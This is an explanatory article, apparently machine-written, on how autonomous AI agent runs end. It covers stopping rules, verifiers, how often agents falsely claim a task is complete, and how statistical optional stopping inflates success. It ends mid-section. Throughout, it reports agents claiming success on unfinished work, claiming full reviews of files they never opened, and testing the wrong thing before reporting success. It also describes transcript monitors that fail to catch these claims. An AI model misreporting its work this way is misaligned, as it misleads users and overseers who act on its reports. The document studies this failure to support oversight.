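# Deciding when an autonomous AI agent's task is finished

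## How an agent's run comes to an end

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a file editor or a command line, in a loop that continues until something ends it. A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the end of the loop. Runs can take anywhere from a minute to days, and nobody watches every step of the long ones, so the agent usually decides when to stop and reports that the job is done. People and programs then act on that report, for example by merging the code or telling a customer that a refund is on its way. How reliable the report is depends partly on what ended the run.

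Suppose a company wants to replace an old database library, used in 300 files, with a new one. On Friday evening an engineer tells an agent to convert all the files, including the scripts that produce the monthly bills, and leaves it to work for two days.

The harness, the software around the model, starts each turn, runs the tools, keeps the state of the run, and can end or prolong the run. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the harness behind the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes the sequence. The harness sends the model the instruction, a description of the tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, requests to use tools, or both. The harness runs the tools and adds their results to the conversation, and the model replies again. Each round trip is a turn. In the migration, the model might spend its first turn searching for the old library's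 name, its second reading a file, and its third editing that file and running the tests. Some time on Sunday it writes "The migration is complete and all tests pass" and requests no tool. The harness treats a reply without tool requests as the final answer, so the run ends even though nobody has looked at the code.

### Ways out of the loop

In the simplest case, a run ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, but this can happen by accident. *ReAct Agent*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to the standard agent in its testing software, warns that models sometimes say they will call a tool and then don't. If the model wrote "Next I will convert the reporting module" without attaching a request, the migration would end with half the files untouched. The institute's agent therefore has to call a tool named submit() to finish. If the model stops using tools without calling submit(),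 the harness sends it a message to continue, or to submit if it believes the task is complete.

A "done" signal of this sort can include a claim about success as well as end the run. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot and told them to make a closing call when the task was complete or when they could not proceed. The call contained a written report and a yes-or-no claim of success, so an agent could stop without claiming success. The meaning of a signal can still be unclear. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated houses, and between 65% and 88% of each main model's false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. The model may have misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to end the run, but the experiment cannot distinguish between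 these explanations.

The harness can also check the agent's work before ending the run. The UK institute's software gives the agent one attempt by default, but a developer can allow several. The harness then scores each submission, and the agent goes back to work after a wrong one. Anthropic's harness lets developers attach code that validates the result when the agent finishes. For the migration, the obvious check is the company's test suite.

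A limit ends a run whether or not the work is finished. Developers cap turns, clock time, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or money, because an agent can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of completing. Anthropic's harness has no turn or cost limit by default, while one of the agent types in Vercel's *Loop Control* stops after 20 steps by default, when a 300-file migration would have barely started. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* also distinguishes clock time from working time, which excludes periods such as the wait for a person's approval, so an agent that waits all Saturday for permission to work in the billing directory uses up clock time but not working time.

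Harnesses respond differently when a run reaches a limit. The UK institute's software ends the run early without an error and scores whatever output exists, nearly always as incorrect. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes an exception, a program error that the developer's own code must handle. Anthropic's harness returns a result with an error label and no final text.

The remaining runs end because of a fault or because a person interrupts them. A failed network request or a crash may stop the loop, but this need not end the run for good. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps the event log outside the harness, so that a new harness can resume from the last event. According to UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*, a person who cancels a run chooses whether to score it or treat it as an error, and that choice can determine whether the run counts as a failure of the agent.

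### The world, the claim and the record

On Sunday evening the agent has converted 280 of the 300 files. The other 20 belong to the billing scripts, which no test covers. This state of the world is separate from the agent's completion claim, which is its statement or signal that the task is done. Here the agent claims "complete, all tests pass". Both are separate from the status that the company's systems record for the task, which is "success".

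A run's recorded status describes how the loop ended, and it can be "success" even when the task is unfinished. The documentation for Anthropic's harness says a run is labeled "success" when "Claude finished the task normally", and the same page tells developers to read the label to learn whether the task succeeded. But the loop ends normally whenever the model stops requesting tools, so the label distinguishes runs the model ended itself from runs stopped by a limit or a crash. The migration gets this label with 20 files still to convert. The documentation of Strands Agents, another toolkit, likewise calls the model's own stop "the normal successful termination".

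A status field may also just record the agent's own claim. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database at the end. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever they had achieved. Advani excluded both from the analysis because an entry that never varies carries no information about the agent's judgement.

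Chen and colleagues measured whether agents achieved a goal and whether they also reported it correctly. The agents saw only camera images, with no signal that an action had worked, since otherwise they could produce a correct report by repeating the simulator's confirmation. An episode's W score is 1 if the goal condition holds in the simulator's hidden state at the end, and 0 otherwise. Its B score is 1 only if W is 1, the agent ended the episode with a report, and the report matches the hidden state. Over 1,000 episodes, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same average W, 40.4% and 39.9%, but InternVL3.5-38B's average B was less than half as high, at 17.4% compared with 37.1%.

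### Names for the errors

A false completion is a claim that a task is done when it is not. Advani calls this "false success" and describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. Lyu and colleagues call it an "overclaim", but that word is more useful for a report of work that the agent's log shows it did not do. If the migration agent writes that it ran the full test suite after every change, but the log contains only four such runs, it has overclaimed, even if all 300 files are correct. The two faults often occur together, but a reviewer has to check the code base for false completions and the log for overclaims.

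An agent can stop too early without saying anything false. For example, an agent that stops at file 180 and says so has still stopped too early if nothing prevented it from continuing. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) list "premature termination" as a type of agent failure in *Diagnosing with Insights*, and Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, also found it in the literature. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes agents that find an excuse to leave a long job, such as "It's getting late, let's pick back up again tomorrow?"

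The opposite fault is carrying on after the work is done, which Bi and colleagues call a "termination miss". In the household experiment, InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it used up its steps without reporting, mostly by continuing to walk around. Slowness doesn't explain these misses, because when any of the ten main models did report correctly, it did so on average within two steps of reaching the goal. In a code base, the extra turns cost money, and each further edit to a finished file could break it.

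An agent may also report failure on work that succeeded. This looks rare, at least on the robot tasks, where the three strongest configurations succeeded 126 times in all and wrongly reported failure twice. When it does happen, whoever repeats the work wastes their effort.

None of these lists should include an honest report of failure. If the new library lacks a function that the billing scripts need, and the agent converts everything else and explains the obstacle, the task is unfinished but the report is correct. A score can fail to distinguish such a report from a false claim of success. In the household experiment, an agent that truthfully reports "fail" on a task with a goal to reach gets a B of 0, the same as one that falsely claims success. Only a separate count of false reports shows the difference.

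An agent's claim that a task cannot be done can still be checked. Under the evaluation instructions in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), such a stop is acceptable only if the agent established the correct, unavoidable reason and no permitted action remained. A missing record does not justify stopping if the task asks the agent to create it and the agent has a tool to do so. By that standard, the migration agent would not be justified in stopping over a missing configuration file, because it could have written the file itself.

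Runs that end at a limit need their own category, because counting a missing claim as bad judgement would confuse an agent that was wrong with one that was cut off before it could answer. The same instructions treat these runs as having no intentional stop from which to judge the agent. On the robot tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of 75 runs, and 69 of those had hit a limit. Four runs by Claude Opus 5 had already succeeded when a limit cut them off.

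### Verifiers and stopping rules

A verifier is any test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects the work. It can make two kinds of error: accepting work that is wrong and rejecting work that is right. The table shows the four possible results. Work is "right" if it meets the completion criteria, which are the conditions fixed in advance that must hold for the task to count as done.

| | Work is right | Work is wrong |
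|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Verifier rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the probability that the verifier accepts wrong work, so its denominator is the right-hand column. The false rejection rate is the probability that it rejects correct work, so its denominator is the left-hand column. A test suite that doesn't cover the billing scripts falsely accepts the unfinished migration. If one of its tests fails whenever the network is slow, the suite will falsely reject a finished migration and send the agent back to change correct code.

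Model verifiers can also be unreliable. In a post on harnesses for building whole applications, an Anthropic engineer describes a reviewing agent that found real faults, decided they were unimportant, and approved the work. The agent needed several rounds of tuning before its grading seemed reasonable.

A manager can't work out how much of the accepted work is wrong from the verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates alone, because the answer also depends on how much of the submitted work is wrong. Suppose a verifier has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%. If 60 of 100 submissions are right, it accepts 57 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so about 7% of what it accepts is wrong. If only 20 are right, it accepts 19 right ones and 8 wrong ones, and the share rises to about 30%.

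A verifier judges work; a stopping rule settles whether to go on working. Write Hₜ for everything in the log up to turn t. A stopping rule assigns to each Hₜ one of two instructions, stop now or go on, and it may use nothing that happens after turn t. "Stop at turn 5,000" is a stopping rule, and so is "stop when the tests pass". Most runs are subject to several at once, and the run ends at the earliest:

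T = min(T_model, T_check, T_limit, T_person)

where each term is the turn at which that rule would stop the run. A harness that stores T without the rule that produced it leaves later readers unable to tell a judgement from a timeout.

### Who proposes, checks, closes and reopens

The question of who decides that a task is finished covers four powers: proposing to close the task, checking the work, closing the task, and reopening it afterwards. In the bare loop, the agent both proposes to close the task and closes it with its last message, and the work may never be checked. When the UK institute's software allows several attempts, the agent proposes closing, a scorer checks the work, and the harness ends the run. In Lyu and colleagues' setup, the agent could end the run itself, but a hidden verifier later determined the recorded outcome, and the agent never received the result.

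Some arrangements leave the agent with most of the control over when a run ends, even though they appear to divide it. Mishra-Sharma describes the "Ralph loop", which asks an agent that claims completion whether it is really done and sends it back to work, for example up to 20 times or until it writes "DONE". The repetition has some use, since Mishra-Sharma reports that agents then admit shortcomings and continue. But the agent still checks its own work and decides when to declare it done. If it has lost track of the billing scripts, it will probably miss them in all 20 reviews.

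The closing authority is the party whose decision ends the task and records it as done. In the migration, that could be the engineer who merges the code on Monday. Reopening a task means changing its status from done back to unfinished. This is technically easy, since Anthropic's harness can restore an old session with its full context. Deciding who may order it is harder. The accountant who finds on the first of the month that no bills went out has the best evidence that the migration was incomplete, but may have no way to change its status.

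### What two days add

The longer an agent runs, the more chances it has to stop wrongly. If every turn had the same independent chance p of a wrong stop, the chance of at least one in n turns would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 63% for p = 0.5% and n = 200. In practice, turns are not independent and the risk varies between them. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached its own estimate of the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Engineers called this "context anxiety" and built a harness that cleared the window and started a fresh agent. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model they tried, did not do this, and Anthropic judged the resets unnecessary. The points in a run where a wrong stop is most likely therefore have to be measured again for each model.

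Long tasks also produce partial results that look complete. In Anthropic's application-building experiment, a single agent built a tool for making video games, and at first the result seemed to match what the engineer expected. The editors opened and characters appeared on the screen. But nothing responded to the controls, because the code connecting the characters to the running game was broken, and the fault wasn't visible from the outside. A migration with 280 converted files and a passing test suite can similarly look complete when it isn't.

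Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* reports two problems when work passes from one session to the next. An agent ran out of context in the middle of a feature and left it half-built and undocumented, so the next agent had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new agent would see that earlier ones had made progress and declare the job done. Work in a single long session is also at risk, because the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may omit specific early instructions. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness sends again with every request, and its sample instructions for the summary include preserving the acceptance criteria. In the migration, the billing scripts were mentioned only in Friday's opening message. If the summary omits them, the agent on Sunday can find that every requirement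 still in its context is met and close the task with 20 files left to do.

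## Measuring how often a declared completion is false

The migration agent declared its work complete with 20 files left to convert. One such run shows that a false completion can happen, but users also need to know how often. To measure the rate, an evaluator has to know whether each task was done, what the agent claimed, and whether the run lasted long enough for the agent to claim anything.

### What to record

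Checking whether a task is finished requires evidence other than the agent's word. For a refund, a program can compare the final database with the one the task should have produced. In the robot tasks of Lyu and colleagues, a hidden program checks where the objects ended up. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the code of published research papers and a nearly bare computer, and asked them to install whatever the code needed. After each of the 51 tasks, a hidden program tried to run a short version of one of the paper's experiments on the computer as the agent had left it.

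The verifier needs testing too, because each time it rejects correct work, it counts a true completion as false. Suppose 7 of every 100 completion claims are false and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct work. It rejects the 7 false claims and about 5 of the 93 true ones, so the measured rate is nearly 12%. This error matters more when false completions are rarer. Wang and colleagues guarded against it by writing a working installation for each task and confirming that all 51 passed.

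A claim of completion is easiest to count when the agent has to choose from fixed answers. The robot agents answered yes or no, and the installation agents had to write SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED in a file. Free-text reports need interpretation, and some fit no category.

With both records, the evaluator can compare the claims with the actual outcomes. This table shows that comparison for all 675 robot runs, totaled over nine combinations of model and harness.

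| | Task done | Task not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent claimed success** | 173 | 74 | 247 |
| **Agent claimed failure** | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| **Run ended without a claim** | 9 | 345 | 354 |

The bottom row holds more than half of the runs, and nearly all of these hit a limit before the agent closed the task. Without that row, the comparison between models is misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed success only five times in 75 runs, so its one false claim, against 13 for Claude Opus 5 in the same harness, doesn't show that it is the more honest of the two.

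The harness's rules also affect which runs reach a final report. In one experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the harness required progress markers from the agent. It ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing and only 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. The final reports therefore come from a selected group of runs, and their accuracy may not hold for the runs that ended without one.

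### Finishing a task and knowing that it is finished

The robot results suggest that the ability to do a task and the ability to judge whether it was done are partly separate. GPT-6 Astra reported 14 of its 20 failures, while Claude Opus 5 reported 14 of its 38. Three of Astra's 57 success claims were false, compared with 13 of Opus's 49. However, Opus ran in the harness that most of the models shared and Astra ran in a different one, which may explain some of the difference.

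Chen and colleagues can separate the two abilities more cleanly because their household experiment scores the state of the world (W) apart from a correct final report on it (B). They tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B. The version that reasons at length before acting reached the goal less often than the other (30.7% of episodes against 39.2%) but scored higher on B (26.4% against 18.9%). Some tasks required no physical action, only a report on something like whether an object was on or off. In these episodes, GPT-5.4 met the world condition 92.8% of the time and gave a correct report 72.0% of the time.

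The difference W − B measures only how often an agent reaches the goal without reporting it, not how honest its reports are. An agent that claims success at the end of every manipulation task has a difference of zero, however often it fails. Claude Sonnet 4 had a difference of only 4 percentage points, even though its typical fault was falsely reporting success. InternVL3.5-38B had a difference of 22.5 points because it repeatedly ran out of steps without reporting.

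Chen and colleagues also tried giving the agents feedback on their actions, like the feedback a physical robot gets from its joints. This raised W for most models. It improved final reports only for models whose reports already tracked the state of the world, so executing tasks better doesn't necessarily make an agent's final reports more accurate.

### Customer service and simulated apps

Advani used far more runs, 9,876 in all, from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each task, the agent works for an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and a program plays the customer. Another program compares the final state with the required one. By that test, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

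Advani then sorted the failures by the agent's last message, using two lists of phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" indicate a completion claim, while "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human" indicate an honest failure. A failed run counts as a false completion if its last message matches only the first list. This gave 616 false completions and 753 honest failures. Advani left the remaining 361 as ambiguous because their last messages matched both lists or neither. In a check of 200 classified runs, human labels matched the phrase-list labels on 91.5%.

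False completions made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and shop tasks, but only 3% (15 of 442) in the telephone tasks. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state, and so can immediately contradict a false "it works now". If this explains the low rate, letting the customer check would be an easy and powerful safeguard. Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis, because only one group of tasks had this feature and that group differs from the others in other ways too. The phrase lists might also contribute to the difference, since many of their phrases concern refunds, bookings and cancellations. However, they left about the same share of failures ambiguous in the telephone tasks (18%) as in the airline tasks (17%), which counts against this explanation.

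The share of failures that were false completions varied even more between models than between tasks. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found that it mostly explained why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

AppWorld allowed a test without phrase lists because its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. After excluding two agent designs that always wrote "success" and runs that wrote nothing, 1,879 failed runs remained. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%), and in many of these cases it had looked things up but changed nothing. The share of failed runs marked "success" was 94.5% for tasks in the music app and 65.2% for tasks in the shopping app. Advani suggests the shopping figure is lower because a missing order is harder to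 overlook.

The AppWorld figure comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier and since replaced by several generations of models. The result confirms that false completions are not just a product of Advani's phrase lists, but it is too old to estimate the rate for agents deployed today.

### Choosing the denominator

The 616 false completions in customer service are 36% of the failures, but a customer who reads "your refund has been processed" doesn't know whether the run failed, and needs to know how often such messages are false. If every successful run also ended in a completion claim, there were 8,146 + 616 = 8,762 claims, and 7% of them were false. The real share may be somewhat higher. Some successful runs probably ended without a clear claim, which would reduce the number of claims, and if all 361 ambiguous failures were completion claims, the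 share would rise to 11%.

The two percentages are linked. Let s be the share of runs that succeed, c the probability that a successful run ends in a completion claim, and f the probability that a failed run does. Then

share of completion claims that are false = (1 − s)f / (sc + (1 − s)f)

An agent that claims completion after every success and after half of its failures has c = 1 and f = 0.5. On tasks where it succeeds 90% of the time, about 5% of its claims are false. On tasks where it succeeds 20% of the time, about 67% are false. A manager who moves a trusted agent to harder work can therefore expect its completion claims to become less reliable, even if c and f stay the same.

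The next table works out four shares for the customer-service runs and the robot runs.

| False completions as a share of | Question it answers | Customer service (Advani) | Robot tasks (Lyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all runs | How many false completions will a given workload produce? | 6% | 11% |
| failed runs | How often does a failure come with a claim of success? | 36% | 15% |
| failed runs with a clear claim | When the agent fails and judges its own work, how often is it wrong? | 45% | 51% |
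| completion claims | When the agent says "done", how often is it wrong? | about 7% | 30% |

The customer-service agents look worse in the second row, and the robot agents look much worse in the fourth. Both comparisons are correct. Most robot failures ended at a limit without a claim of completion, which lowers the robot agents' figure in the second row, and those agents rarely succeeded, which raises their figure in the fourth. Advani's 75.8% for AppWorld belongs in the third row because the count leaves out runs without a status. The fourth-row figure for the same two agent designs is 71%, the share of their 2,014 "success" entries that were false.

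The last row is the one to use when deciding whether to act on an agent's report, and the third is the one to use when comparing two models' honesty. That comparison should include the number of missing claims and, ideally, use the same tasks for both models.

### Detecting false completions from the transcript

Checking the real state of the world often takes a lot of work, so developers commonly ask a second language model to read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani used AUROC to measure how well such judges separate false completions from real successes. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false completion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

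Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, served as judges, each with five different prompts. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's last message. With the full task specification, including the expected actions, it scored 0.63. The judges seem to have relied on tone. When Advani had them compare false completions with honest failures, they systematically rated the honest failures as worse, although neither kind of run had done the task.

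Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words in a transcript and learn which ones predict a false completion. On customer service tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. A 184-million-parameter neural network did no better. One of the classifiers takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

The gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is real, but two of Advani's other comparisons are weaker than they look. In the first, reviewers inspect the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, and the classifier finds 72% of the false completions while the best judge finds 13%. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged were false completions, which implies that false completions made up about 7% of all the runs it examined. For the judge, 58% of the flagged runs were false completions, which implies a share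 of about 45%, in line with the balanced sample Advani used for judges. With a share that high, inspecting 10% of the runs can catch at most about 22% of the false completions, however good the judge is. So the claim that classifiers find four to eight times as many false completions for the same effort is based on two different mixtures of runs. AUROC is the fairer measure because it does not depend on the mixture.

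The second concerns AppWorld, where the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and the classifier 0.95. All the runs in that comparison had failed, so a perfect judge, asked whether the agent completed the task, would answer "no" every time and have an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier learned to tell which failed agents had written "success" and which had written "fail", which anyone can read directly from the database. Neither score measures how well a monitor would find the false entries among the "success" entries.

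The classifiers also perform worse on kinds of task they weren't trained on. Their scores fell to about 0.69 when they were trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, and a simple classifier needed around 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting to recover. *RECEIPT* (2026) tested agents on web-service operations and found that a classifier that read finished runs caught only 6 of 34 false completions while flagging 10% of runs. Advani recommends using such classifiers only to choose which runs a person should look at.

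### Claims about the work itself

Some tasks have no final state to compare with a correct one. When an agent reviews a code base, for example, the result is a report, and much of its value depends on what the agent looked at. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim on such tasks. They gave 12 models five jobs: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, the vetting of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents. The material fitted into the context windows of all eight commercial models, so those models had room to read all of it. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs.

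A program counted a file as opened if the log showed at least one line unique to that file in a tool's output. Even by this generous rule, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in its final report. In another 213 it didn't mention the unopened files, and in 152 it disclosed them. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading; they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

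A model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports, but it had a much easier job than Advani's judges. It received a list of the files that the agent had and hadn't opened, and only had to decide what the report said about them. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgement eight times, all eight agreed in 91% of cases. Where a program can establish the facts, it is probably better to let it do so and use a model only to read the claim.

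On its own, the 67.9% is weak evidence of the quality of the reviews, because a good reviewer doesn't read everything. An experienced engineer with 221 files to check might read the payment code closely and search the rest for known dangers. But this doesn't excuse the 409 explicit claims, because an agent that reads selectively can say so. Claude Opus 5 did that in one release check, reporting that it had read about 100 files in full and covered the remaining 120 or so with targeted searches.

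The 213 silent reports are harder to judge. In another release check, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. This would mislead some readers, while others would notice the wording. Which model looks better depends on whether such reports count as overclaims. Among incomplete reviews, Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 10% and Claude Opus 5 in 59%. Including silent reports raises Grok-4.6's rate to 76%, while Claude Opus 5's stays at 59% because whenever it left a gap unmentioned, it also made a false claim. The defensible figure for overclaims in the strict sense is 52.8% of incomplete reviews.

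Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, against 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 1.8% of the others, so the misses came from the unread files, not the false claim itself. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that files still needed checking.

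The choice of denominator also matters in a further experiment of 1,200 runs, in which Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to delegate part of the reading to other agents or forbade it. With delegation, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 30% of all reviews, an improvement for someone who receives the reports. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the misleading share of them rose from 81% to 94%. That rise does not necessarily mean that delegation makes agents less honest, because the reviews that stay incomplete despite delegation may be ones that were more likely to be misreported anyway.

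Smyth and colleagues used a narrow set of only five jobs, which they designed to be demanding, partly because smaller collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this.

### Why an agent's own checks can mislead it

Many agents that report a false completion have tested their work first. The five models tested by Wang and colleagues made 255 attempts at installing research software and failed 181 times. The agent itself ended 102 of the failed runs, falsely reporting SUCCESS in 60 and reporting only partial success in 32. Among the runs that the agent ended and that passed the hidden check, at most 58 were reported as SUCCESS, so at least half of the SUCCESS reports in self-ended runs were false.

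GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro account for 32 of the 102 self-ended failures, and in all 32 the agent had run a meaningful test on the software before it stopped. But each test was either weaker than the task required or tested something else, which Wang and colleagues call "self-validation drift". One example involved a paper on a method for adapting a language model. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the paper's own small library, wrote a test around a toy model, saw it pass, and reported SUCCESS. The paper's real experiment also needs a standard package for loading language models. The agent had not installed it, so the hidden check crashed.

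The instructions may be partly to blame. They told the agent to confirm the setup with a simple test, "e.g. a small demo", and not to run the full experiments. The agent was not told that the verifier would run a shortened version of a real experiment. An engineer given the same instructions might also have stopped at a demo, though a careful one would have chosen a demo that used the paper's main program. The instructions are less of an excuse for GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.20. In 16 of their 70 self-ended failures, they had checked only that the software would load, print its help text or run a toy example, or had only written the report.

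A limit can also stop a run whose work is good enough. Of the 94 runs that hit a limit on time or steps, 15 passed the hidden check. Seven of these were among GPT-5.3-Codex's 16 timed-out runs. An evaluator who records every timeout as a failure without running the verifier would miss such passes.

### Reports in real coding sessions

The figures above come from tests that researchers designed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead examined recorded sessions between developers and coding agents in public repositories. They took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions and compared every checkable statement in it with the log up to that point. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one statement that the log contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more such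 statements.

This differs from a false completion rate, because a report can contain a false statement about work that is otherwise fine. One agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. The new items existed, and only the count was wrong. A report can also describe individual steps accurately but reach a false conclusion. One agent merged a developer's changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the change the developer was waiting for had not arrived. A reviewer who checked only that the tests passed would have missed the error.

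Yang and colleagues classified the errors in 339 claims from 258 cases in which a user objected and the agent then conceded. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent's work had achieved. Smaller numbers of claims misreported an observation, credited a result to the wrong file or version, or gave an unsupported technical explanation. The sample excludes errors that no user noticed, so the proportions may differ among reports in general. Users needed a median of three further messages to settle a disputed claim.

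Yang and colleagues also built a detector, and its results are more encouraging than Advani's for model judges. The detector uses GPT-6 Astra, which reads the report and the log, picks out each checkable claim and looks for evidence. It found 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unsupported. Given only a one-line request, the same model found 60%. The model is newer than Advani's judges and was asked a more specific question. It was also held to an easier standard, the judgments of people who had read the same logs, whereas Advani used the final state of a database. If the log lacks the decisive fact, as it might when no test covers the billing scripts, such a detector can at best flag the claim as unsupported.

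### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Someone looking for a single number could collect the headline figures and take their mean. The table shows why the result would be meaningless.

| Study | What counts as false | As a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | the last message claims success, the final state is wrong | failed runs | 36% |
| Lyu and colleagues | the agent answers "yes", the hidden check fails | completion claims | 30% |
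| Wang and colleagues | the agent writes SUCCESS, the experiment does not run | failed runs that the agent ended | 59% |
| Smyth and colleagues | the report claims a full review or conceals a gap | incomplete reviews | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues | at least one statement lacks support in the log | work reports | 37% |

Converting these rates to one denominator would make them only slightly more comparable, because the tasks and models also differ. The formula for false claims shows that task difficulty alone can strongly affect the rate, and the models range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra. Researchers also tend to choose tasks on which agents fail often enough to study, so most of these rates are probably higher than they would be on routine work. Even under a narrow definition, rates vary widely between models. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), where agents find and carry out tasks in a simulated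 workplace, GPT-5.4-mini claimed completion without having acted in 27.5% of the tasks it took up, and the next worst model did so in 14.8%.

Across the studies, false completions appeared with every kind of ground truth, whether a database, a simulator, a rerun experiment or a log, so they are unlikely to result from a flaw in one method. They also appeared in strong models. The best robot agent still made three false claims, and Smyth and colleagues found no sign, within either of the two model families they compared, that more capable models were more candid about incomplete reviews. False claims often came with real tests, real edits and a confident summary, so none of these is good evidence that the whole task is done.

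A company that wants to know how often its own agent falsely claims completion has to measure the rate on its own tasks. It could draw 200 completion claims at random and have someone check the work behind each one without relying on the agent's report. If 14 are false, the estimate is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 11%. The sample has to come from all completion claims, because complaints reveal only the false completions that somebody noticed. Runs that ended without a claim need a separate sample.

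## How stopping at the first passing check inflates success

An agent that works until the tests pass can finish only after a passing check, whether the work is right or the check was wrong that time. That final pass is therefore weaker evidence that the work is right than a pass on a single check planned in advance. Statisticians use the term "optional stopping" for choosing when to stop after looking at the results so far. They worked out its effects for medical trials long before language models existed, and much of the arithmetic also applies to agents.

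### Repeated looks at accumulating data

Suppose researchers give some patients a drug and others a placebo. A difference between the groups is "significant at the 5% level" if a useless drug would produce one at least that large in only 5% of trials. That 5% applies to a single test on a number of patients fixed in advance. Researchers often want to test sooner, because a convincing difference would let them end the trial, and *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) describes such early tests as common practice. But a researcher who tests after every batch of patients and stops at the first significant result has another chance of mistaking a useless drug for an effective one each time.

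In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how these chances add up for several kinds of measurement. The table gives their results for normally distributed (bell-curve) measurements when the drug does nothing and the researcher tests at the 5% level at every look.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one "significant" result |
|---|---|
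| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

Armitage and colleagues asked whether it takes a very large number of tests for the error to become noticeable. Five looks nearly triple it. McPherson later calculated that keeping the overall error at 5% over ten looks requires testing at about 1.07% each time, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

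The last row of the table needs an explanation, because the error grows so slowly that it might seem to level off. Let Sₙ be the sum of the first n measurements, each with mean 0 and variance 1 if the drug does nothing. The test finds a significant result when zₙ = Sₙ/√n is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Once the researcher has 100 times as many measurements,

z₁₀₀ₙ = 0.1 zₙ + 0.995 z′

where z′ is the same statistic calculated from the new measurements alone. The old data now have only a tenth of their former weight, so the result is almost a fresh draw, with a chance of about 5% of crossing the line. The researcher gets another such draw at 10,000n, another at 1,000,000n, and so on. With infinitely many nearly independent draws, a crossing is certain to happen eventually. The same argument works for a line at three or five standard deviations. But each new draw takes 100 times as much data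 as the one before, which is why even 1,000 looks bring the error only to 53%.

### Trials stopped early for benefit

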